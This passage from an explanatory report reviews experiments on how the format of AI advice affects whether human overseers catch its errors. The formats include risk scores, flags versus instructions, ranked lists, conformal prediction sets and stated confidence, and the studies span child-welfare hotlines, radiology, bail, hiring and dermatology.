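The workers had good information to check the score against. They heard or read the allegation, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that workers hired later and trained with the score might not do as well.

These conditions made this kind of error easier to notice, because a score that omitted a family's history would conflict with the records. If the models had misjudged a family despite correct inputs, there would have been no such conflict, and workers might have found the error much harder to see.

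### Wrong categories on mammograms

Professionals did far worse in the mammography experiment mentioned earlier (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*), where wrong suggested categories misled even very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists' correct readings fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as large a drop as the beginners'. The categories came from BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion on which each level has a usual follow-up, such as a biopsy, so suggesting a category came close to recommending an action.

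This kind of category is also the answer the radiologist has to give, so the radiologist can copy it. A hotline worker who sees a score of 14 still has to decide whether it justifies an investigation. This difference in format may explain part of the contrast with the hotline, but so may other differences. The radiologists had no separate record that could expose a wrong suggestion. The first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Their mistakes didn't affect any patients, while a hotline worker's mistake could leave a child in danger.

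Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that Dratsch's own proposals include showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested neither.

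Replacing the category with a mark on the image would not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in 23.3% when the AI had falsely marked a normal variation as an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63.3% of readings in both conditions. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern makes sense, because a mark saves the reader from searching but the reader still needs the skill to recognise that the marked vessel is normal.

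### Flags and instructions from the same model

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) came closer to changing only the format. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The man's race and whether he was Muslim varied at random.

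Some participants had no AI. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had trained one version, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of those who saw advice got an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others got a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The flag group saw no flag when the instruction would have recommended medical help.

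Without AI, participants treated men about equally regardless of race or religion. When the AI gave biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary left out. For non-experts, the increases were 55% and 72%. When the AI gave biased flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant difference by race or religion.

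That result may mean that the flags helped people recognise bad advice, or that they led people to pay less attention to all advice. The table shows how much a suggestion to call the police, or the equivalent flag, multiplied the odds that participants would call. A value of 1 means no effect.

| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
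|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

For non-experts, the flags seem to be just weaker advice. Neither model's flags had a detectable effect on them, so they avoided the biased model's influence but also missed any benefit the unbiased model could have offered.

The clinicians' results are more promising. They followed instructions from both models about equally, but they followed only the unbiased model's flags. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the difference in their response to the two models' flags is borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05). But this difference would have to be larger than the one for instructions to show that flags helped clinicians distinguish between the models. The same method gives p ≈ 0.16 for that comparison, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.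 Adam and colleagues point out that the biased model suggested the police more often overall. Clinicians may have discounted its flags simply because there were so many.

The experiment had no answer key either and measured unequal treatment, so its results don't show how many wrong suggestions participants caught. They do show that wording affected participants' decisions. Under the rule participants had received, a warning of violence and a recommendation to call the police meant nearly the same thing, but the recommendation had much more influence.

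### Risk scores in bail hearings

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score and a recommendation together in real court hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They used an updated version of the data behind *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The trial randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that separately scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combined the three scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources and risk tolerance, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or release without payment.

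| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required no cash when the formula recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Judge required cash when the formula recommended release without payment | 15% | 11% |

Judges moved towards the recommendation in both directions, but they rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, a much higher rate than for the lenient recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar pattern from Maryland, where clerical errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges more readily accepted sentences that were mistakenly low for violent offences and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. An override rate averaged over all of a system's outputs can hide this difference.

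Accuracy is hard to measure in court because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a decision the judge did not make. Random assignment made the two groups of defendants alike on average, so the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between judges with and without the assessment, but not the error rates themselves. They counted a decision as wrong if it required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released without payment someone who went on to miss court or offend.

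The study found no significant improvement, and judges who saw the assessment did not override it more accurately. The formula alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, so the judges had good reason to reject many of its harsher recommendations.

Findings from other courts differ. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. So frequent overrides may indicate good oversight in one court and poor oversight in another. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

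### Different displays of the same score

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of showing the same number, whereas the Dane County trial compared an assessment with no assessment. Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people online for a task about bail and 732 for one about loans. Each person read 40 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that a borrower would fail to repay. One group worked without an algorithm, and the others saw the algorithm's estimate in one of five arrangements.

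The researchers scored each answer as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicts a 40% chance of default scores 0.84 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults.

| What participants saw | Average score, bail | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
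| The estimate, after making their own prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The estimate, with the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *The algorithm alone* | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In the two remaining arrangements, participants saw either an explanation or an answer form already filled in with the algorithm's estimate. Neither led to significantly different scores from showing the plain number. The prefilled form was the closest this experiment came to a recommended answer, because participants had to change the estimate to give a different one. Telling participants the outcomes made their predictions worse. Each outcome was a yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants shifted towards extreme predictions such as 0%.

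Much of these gains could have come from people learning how common bad outcomes were. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75, which matches the group without an algorithm in the bail task. Someone who always answered 30%, close to the true rate in both tasks, would score about 0.78 for bail and 0.81 for loans, roughly what people achieved with the best display. The averages therefore don't show how well people could tell one case from another.

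Green and Chen tested more directly whether participants knew when to rely on the algorithm, using five displays in each of two tasks. Participants relied more on the algorithm's better predictions in only one of the ten combinations, the loan task with explanations. In three of the bail conditions they relied *less* on the better predictions, and in the other six combinations there was no clear relationship between reliance and prediction quality.

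The number also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people would have guessed unaided, participants who saw the plain number moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants, but 12% of the way for white defendants. The gap was much smaller among those who made their own prediction first.

All of these participants were laypeople making predictions. A judge must also weigh risk against other concerns, such as the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted, and a risk score may change that balance too. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen's talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw risk assessments. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government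 Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that a new score could change public policy without democratic debate if officials react in the same way. A score draws attention to the one consideration it measures, even though it doesn't tell the judge what to do.

### Does showing the number help?

None of these studies gave one group of overseers a number and another group the category or instruction derived from it, then counted the errors each group caught. Hotline workers saw the number and the mandatory label together. Green and Chen showed the number to everyone who had the algorithm's help. Adam and colleagues compared a flag with an instruction, neither of which contained a number. Albright isolated the effect of an instruction, but measured leniency rather than accuracy.

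The main argument for showing the score is therefore that it keeps information that categories and instructions remove. This information helps only an overseer who can act on it. A judge who sees a 13 next to a cut-off of 14 can recheck the one or two facts that would change the category, but someone who has only the profile and the score, like Green and Chen's participants, has little to recheck. The score must also be reliable enough for its distance from the cut-off to be informative, which depends partly on calibration, the match between stated risks and real frequencies.

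An organisation could run the missing comparison itself by giving similar overseers the same cases, records and model, and varying only whether they see the score, the category or the instruction. If the score helps, it should help most near the cut-offs, where a category leaves out the most useful information, so a test made up mostly of clear cases could easily miss the benefit.

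## Showing a ranked list or a set of possible answers

A score, a flag or an instruction gives the overseer one verdict on each case. Designers can instead show several possibilities, which should help overseers recover from errors. But lists can also hide mistakes, and how they do so depends on what they contain.

| Display | Example | How a mistake can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of many cases | Waiting chest scans, sorted by urgency | A scan with a clot is near the bottom, and nobody opens it for hours |
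| Ranking of answers to one case | 1. Pneumonia; 2. Pulmonary embolism; 3. Image artefact | The right answer is second or missing, and the overseer accepts the first |
| Unordered prediction set | Pneumonia or image artefact | The set omits the embolism but looks complete |

### Ranked candidates in hiring

Recruiters often work from ranked lists of applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that qualified people are screened out because their CVs don't match the job description exactly. Recruiters can't correct this mistake if they never see those applicants.

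Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, measured how much position matters when employers do see every candidate. They asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten candidates, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the researchers chose lists where TaskRabbit had ranked most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a "fair" order that moved women up. The table shows how often their first choice was a woman.

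| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone move | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Every order contained the same ten candidates, all visible on one screen. Order had less influence on the four choices taken together. For the moving job, women made up 23.3% of those choices with TaskRabbit's order and 28.5% with the fair order.

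Participants were more willing to depart from the ranking when the profiles gave them a reason. On one list, the woman in sixth place had completed ten tasks, more than any other candidate. When candidates appeared in TaskRabbit's order, women received between 25% and 48% of first choices from that list, depending on the job. On another list, women with records much like the men's filled the last three places, and they received 2% to 8% of first choices. People can probably catch a ranking error more easily when the screen also shows evidence against it.

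The participants had some reason to defer to the algorithm, because the researchers told them it had analysed full CVs that the participants could not see. There was also no right answer about whom to hire, so the experiment measured how much the order influenced people, not how many errors they caught. *BiasLab* (2026) describes another experiment with no right answer, which measured the influence of recommendations from a racially biased AI. People who received them picked the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

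Experience may not protect recruiters from what one study called "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes the study, in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a better AI.

As a precaution, recruiters can look beyond the top of the list. Recruiters at Jobindex, the job site that *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* studied, supplement the algorithm's recommendations with manual searches. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) presents a prototype with a second table of candidates whose rank is uncertain, and recruiters can adjust how many it shows. This table would not help a candidate whom the model underrates with high confidence.

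### Ranked diagnoses in radiology

The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives the most direct comparison of a ranked list with other formats. Of the 101 radiologists, 24 worked alone, 24 saw GPT-4's single answer, 30 saw a ranked list with a short reason for each diagnosis, and 23 saw step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses, so they could always give one that GPT-4 had not suggested.

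| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the top entry, 80% for any entry | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

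A radiologist "followed" the list if they gave its top entry. The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. Across the 2,020 assessments, radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the single answer (P = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (P = 0.004).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The figures fit that explanation when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single answer, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in those two groups. Sensitivity (d′), estimated from the rates, was about 1.8 to 2.1 with the reasoning, 1.4 to 2.0 with the single answer and no more than 0.8 with the list. Radiologists also had few errors to catch, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases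 with the reasoning and five with the single answer.

The researchers used a different prompt for each format, so GPT-4's answers also changed. The reasoning prompt produced one more correct diagnosis out of 20 than the single-answer prompt. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed correct diagnoses about 92% of the time, so that one case could account for up to 4.6 points of the 7.2-point gap. The top entry on the list was correct in three fewer cases than the diagnosis with reasoning, a difference that could account for the whole 9.7-point gap.

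The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. One was a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and it still favoured the reasoning over both other formats. But the researchers usually count a list as correct if any of its five entries is right. If they did so in the regression, they treated three lists with a wrong top entry as correct advice.

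They also ran a comparison limited to the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists got 94.0% right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single answer and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. These percentages are consistent with a comparison of just eight cases, and such high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them, so the comparison can't show much about whether radiologists catch its errors. Spitzer and colleagues note that it also leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

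This experiment therefore provides only weak support for showing step-by-step reasoning rather than a plain answer, and later trials of explanations are also relevant to that choice. None of the groups was as accurate as GPT-4 alone.

### Why radiologists followed the top of the list

It is more striking that radiologists so often followed the top entry when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that an "illusion of completeness" may explain this. The idea comes from research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People who see several named causes tend to overlook those that the diagram leaves out. A radiologist who sees five diagnoses might likewise be less likely to think of a sixth.

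GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in three, and left it out in four. The third, fourth and fifth entries were never right. A list of two would have contained the right diagnosis just as often, given readers less to read, and perhaps looked less complete.

But this illusion can explain why radiologists stayed within the list, but not why they chose the top entry, particularly when the right diagnosis was directly below it. They knew the list ran from most to least likely, which may have influenced them, and weak alternatives may also have made the first entry look stronger. Or the wrong top entries may have been more tempting than the wrong answers in the other formats, since they came from partly different cases. Researchers could test whether the order mattered by showing some radiologists the same five diagnoses in random order.

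### How conformal prediction builds a set

A list of fixed length is too long for an easy case and may be too short for a hard one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that varies the number of answers from case to case, so that the sets contain the true answer at a rate chosen in advance, called the coverage.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage. It collects 99 scans with known diagnoses that the model did not learn from. For each scan, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the model found the truth surprising. The hospital then sorts the 99 scores and takes one as its cut-off. With n scans, the position of the cut-off is

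(n + 1) × coverage = 100 × 0.9 = 90

so the hospital uses the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. For each new scan, the set then includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

| | Embolism | Pneumonia | Artefact | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 81% | 12% | 7% | Embolism |
| Doubtful scan | 48% | 40% | 12% | Embolism or pneumonia |

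Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why this works. If the new scan comes from the same mix of patients as the other 99, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Poor probabilities make the sets larger but don't change the coverage.

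The 90% is an average over all the samples of 99 scans the hospital might have collected. With so few scans, the hospital's actual coverage will often be about three points higher or lower, and a larger sample narrows this range. The guarantee no longer holds if the patients change, for instance if the hospital starts scanning children.

A set of possible answers can include the right one even when the model's top prediction is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the sets contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the top prediction was wrong. A doctor could have picked the right label from the set in those cases, but no doctors took part, so the study didn't measure how often they would.

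### Do people decide better with prediction sets?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with lists of fixed length. The 450 participants either named an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. A third had no help, a third saw the AI's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers built the sets to include the correct answer as often as the three-item lists did, and didn't show which answer the AI ranked as most likely.

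| Task | Set contained the right answer | Average answers in a set | AI's top answer right | Sets against three-item lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 83.3% | More accurate (p = 0.01) |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 67.2% | More accurate (p = 0.02) |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 91.1% | More accurate (p = 0.0008) |

On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-item lists. Most of the benefit came from sets with only one answer, which showed people that the AI was confident. When the researchers gave a new group larger sets with the same intended coverage, fewer sets had just one answer and accuracy was 56.9%.

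A set with one answer is the same as a plain recommendation. The trial had no group that saw only the AI's top answer, so it can't show that showing sets is better than showing that answer alone. On the emotion and name tasks, people were less accurate than the AI's top answer, whichever kind of help they had.

The trial also didn't show how often people caught the AI's errors. On the emotion task, participants chose an answer from the conformal set 92% of the time, which matches its coverage (the share of sets that contained the right answer). This match doesn't establish that their reliance was well judged, because people who left the set at random in 8% of cases would get the same figure, and they would catch only 8% of the sets that lacked the right answer. There were signs that people relied too much on the sets for objects that the AI often misidentified, such as bandages, batteries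 and buckets, where they tended to do worse than people without help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include a single answer. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no AI output, the AI's top answer, its ten most likely answers, or a conformal set. The top answer and the list of ten came with the AI's probabilities, but the sets did not. Overall accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with the single answer, 64% with the list and 66% with the set.

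The results varied widely between images, which these averages don't show. The researchers had degraded some of the images with effects such as blur, snow or frost. On the hardest of these, the AI's top answer was nearly always wrong, which makes them a good test of recovery.

| What participants saw | Right label on screen (sets of about 30 labels) | Participants right (sets of about 30) | Right label on screen (sets of about 91 labels) | Participants right (sets of about 91) |
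|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Single answer | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| List of ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

For the images with sets of about 30 labels, the AI's top answer was always wrong, so people who saw it had to reject it to be right. Seeing only that answer made people less accurate than they were alone, while seeing the set nearly doubled their accuracy. For the images with sets of about 91 labels, the set made no difference. The list of ten omitted the right label for eight in ten of these images, and people who saw it were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% without AI.

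The extra choices made people less accurate on degraded images that were still easy to recognise. People were right 79.5% of the time with the set and 89.6% with the single answer, although both displays always contained the right label.

People also missed right answers that were on the screen. On undegraded images, the right label was displayed for 60% of the wrong answers from people shown a set and 80% of those from people shown a list. People shown a single answer were more likely to search for a better label (60%) than people shown a list or set (under 30%). This may be because longer displays look complete, but they also contain the right label more often, so people have less reason to search.

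### Requiring a choice from the set

Some systems require people to choose an answer from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people labelled images with and without this requirement. Those who had to choose from the set did better than those who also had an "Other" option. People were also more likely to find the right label when the set was smaller.

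*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of decisions. In the trial, 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires, and some could choose only from actions that an AI had shortlisted. Those players did about 30% better than people who played alone and over 2% better than the AI alone, a rare example of complementary performance.

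Requiring people to choose from the set is hard to reconcile with oversight, because when the set omits the right answer, the overseer can't correct the error even if they notice it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study cases in which a person would have been right alone but the set excludes their answer. For example, if sets omit the right answer in 8% of cases, and people would have got half of those right unaided, the restriction causes a mistake in 4% of all cases. Average accuracy can still rise if the sets prevent more mistakes than they cause.

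Straitouri and colleagues offer a way to limit how often this happens. Their method uses only records of decisions people make alone, but it relies on assumptions about how people respond to smaller and larger sets. They found a trade-off between the accuracy of the decisions and the harm the system causes. To get the gains from shorter lists while still letting people override them, a designer could offer an "Other" option that requires a reason. This would discourage careless overrides, though it might discourage justified ones too.

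### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

Hullman and colleagues question whether a coverage guarantee gives people the information they need for a decision. Their first concern is that the guarantee applies to sets on average, not to the particular set on the screen. Suppose a hospital uses sets that are guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. Of its 1,000 patients, 900 have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the common cases and 45% of the rare ones, they contain it for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, which meets the guarantee. But a doctor with a rare case has only a 45% chance of seeing a set that contains the true diagnosis.

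Even specialists describe the guarantee loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), an introduction to the method, says a 95% set containing diseases B and D means that the disease is one of the two "with 95% probability". In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, participants read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set.

This misreading can make a doctor drop a correct diagnosis. In an example based on one by Hullman and colleagues, a doctor thinks disease A has a 1/2 chance, B a 1/3 chance and C a 1/6 chance. The AI then shows a 95% set containing only B and C. If the doctor takes this to mean a 95% chance that this patient has B or C, the doctor will lower A to 5% and raise B to 63%. But if sets for patients like this one contain the correct diagnosis only 70% of the time, the chance of A is 30%.

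The hospital could check coverage separately for the groups that matter most, but this takes far more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method that aims to limit dangerous errors in severe cases, using three kinds of medical image. The method could certify an overall error limit of 5% for two of them, but could not certify a limit of 1% for any. After correction for the number of claims tested, there were too few severe cases to certify 1% even if the method had made no errors. By a standard calculation, certifying 1% for a single claim at 95% confidence requires 299 severe cases without an error.

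A set also doesn't show which of its members is likeliest. Melanoma and psoriasis might have probabilities of 50% and 45%, or 80% and 16%, and the doctor would see the same set either way. Hullman and colleagues point out that there is therefore no single best way to use a set. Some people form their own view and check whether it is included, while others consider only the answers shown. A cautious doctor could choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, such as sending the patient to a specialist in case it is melanoma. Recent theoretical work supports that strategy for people who want to avoid the worst outcome, but following it would send many patients with psoriasis to specialists unnecessarily. Showing a probability for each answer would avoid some of this ambiguity if the probabilities were well calibrated.

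If the patient turned out to have psoriasis, a trial that scores only the final diagnosis would mark the same doctor wrong. Hullman and colleagues argue that such scoring ignores what the doctor could have known and how much worse it is to miss a melanoma. Both labelling trials mainly measured accuracy, which is reasonable for naming objects but less so for medicine.

Overseers may also know things the model does not. A doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to reject every answer in the set, since the coverage was calculated without that information. The participants in the labelling trials had no such information, so their results may not carry over to experts who have it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes using this knowledge by first asking the person for a set of plausible answers. An algorithm then combines that set with the AI's information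 to produce a final set, and limits how often it discards a right answer the person had included.

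## Stating how likely the system is to be right

Designers can have the system show how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure", instead of listing possible answers. This helps overseers find errors only if the stated confidence is informative and they respond to it sensibly.

### Calibration is not enough

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, define perfect calibration as

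P(event happens | system states b) = b, for every value of b

A system is miscalibrated if more or fewer than 80% of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of a clot actually show one. A system can also state the probability that its answer is right. In a yes-or-no case, the two numbers give the same information, since a 20% chance of a clot is the same as 80% confidence in "no clot".

This definition doesn't require the number to vary. An AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 cases could state 90% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the number wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. The table compares this AI with another calibrated one that also makes 100 errors but states three different levels of confidence.

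| Stated confidence | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers among 200 cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI: 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Second AI: 99% | 500 | 5 | 2 |
| Second AI: 95% | 300 | 15 | 10 |
| Second AI: 60% | 200 | 80 | 80 |

An overseer with time for 200 checks will come across about 20 errors with the first AI, and 80 with the second if the checks go to the 60% cases. Researchers often measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the first AI, which is no better than chance, and about 0.87 for the second.

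The second AI's other 20 errors are spread over 800 cases that look safe. Its probabilities are calibrated, so one in 100 of its answers at 99% is wrong, but they don't show which one. Finding the five errors at 99% could take 500 checks, which would cost more than they save with the figures used earlier. A sensible overseer will skip those checks and miss the confident errors.

An AI's stated probabilities can also separate its errors from its correct answers well while being badly calibrated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia. Its stated probabilities were off by 8.9 percentage points on average. The researchers corrected these with isotonic regression, which replaces the stated probabilities with observed frequencies without reversing the order of any two cases. The average gap fell to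 0.8 points, and accuracy barely changed (79.5% to 79.7%). Because the order is the same apart from new ties, an overseer who always checks the 200 most doubtful cases would gain almost nothing from the correction. Calibration matters more when the overseer has to decide how many cases to check or weigh the AI's number against their own opinion.

### People respond to confidence but don't always decide better

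In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether adults in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. Half the participants also read how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had confirmed that these figures were well calibrated, and they drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

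Participants who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its answer considerably more often when confidence was above 80%, much as a designer would hope. Participants who didn't see the figures switched about equally often at every level of confidence. However, seeing the figures did not make participants' final decisions more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants had no better answers to substitute for the AI's. In a yes-or-no task, an answer with 55% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong, so overriding it improves accuracy only if the overseer is right on more than 55% of such cases. Participants were right 65% of the time overall, compared with 75% for the AI, and they did worse than the AI in every confidence band, including the lowest. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, and they seldom disagreed with it on the easy ones. The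 experiment divided 72 people among eight conditions, so it could also have missed a modest improvement.

A low number may therefore help most when the overseer can do something other than think harder, such as order another test or open a file the AI has not seen. Other results are more favourable. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and an AI of comparable accuracy did better together when people saw the AI's confidence, and adding explanations brought no further gain. In Papantonis and Belle's own study, 112 people did an updated version of the income task, and their confidence in themselves also significantly affected joint accuracy.

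People also reject right answers when the AI states low confidence. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loans and job applicants. When the AI was right, high stated confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person was right too. The paper's regression implies that people who saw a general explanation of the model followed about 73% of its right answers at high confidence and 49% at low confidence. Rejecting half of the right answers does little harm if the AI is wrong nearly as often as it is right at low confidence, but it does more harm if the stated confidence is lower than the AI's accuracy warrants.

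The same paper is less clear about how often people copied low-confidence wrong answers. Its text gives rates of 11% to 28%, depending on the type of explanation and how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, but its regression coefficients imply 62% to 81% in the hiring task. The analysis uses 133 decisions and excludes high-confidence wrong answers.

### Probabilities for skin cancer

The largest comparison of probabilities with other formats comes from dermatology. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler et al., 2020) tested 302 people from 41 countries, over half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose one of seven diagnoses for each picture of a pigmented skin lesion, first alone and then with one of four kinds of support, three of which came from the same neural network.

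| Support | Effect on diagnosis | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, selected by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improvement | 4.5 seconds |

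The task favoured detailed probabilities because three of the seven diagnoses were malignant, so a rater who saw "84% malignant" still had to work out which of the three it was. Tschandl and colleagues note that the single figure may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Raters who were shown similar images had to infer a diagnosis by comparing them, and over time they looked at fewer images.

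The seven probabilities also revealed the AI's top answer, and raters who changed their diagnosis nearly always switched to it. No group saw that answer without the probabilities, so the experiment can't show how much of the 13-point gain came from the probabilities themselves. The probabilities did have some influence. Raters gave up their own diagnosis more often when the AI gave its top answer a much higher probability, and they mostly kept their own only if the AI ranked it second or third.

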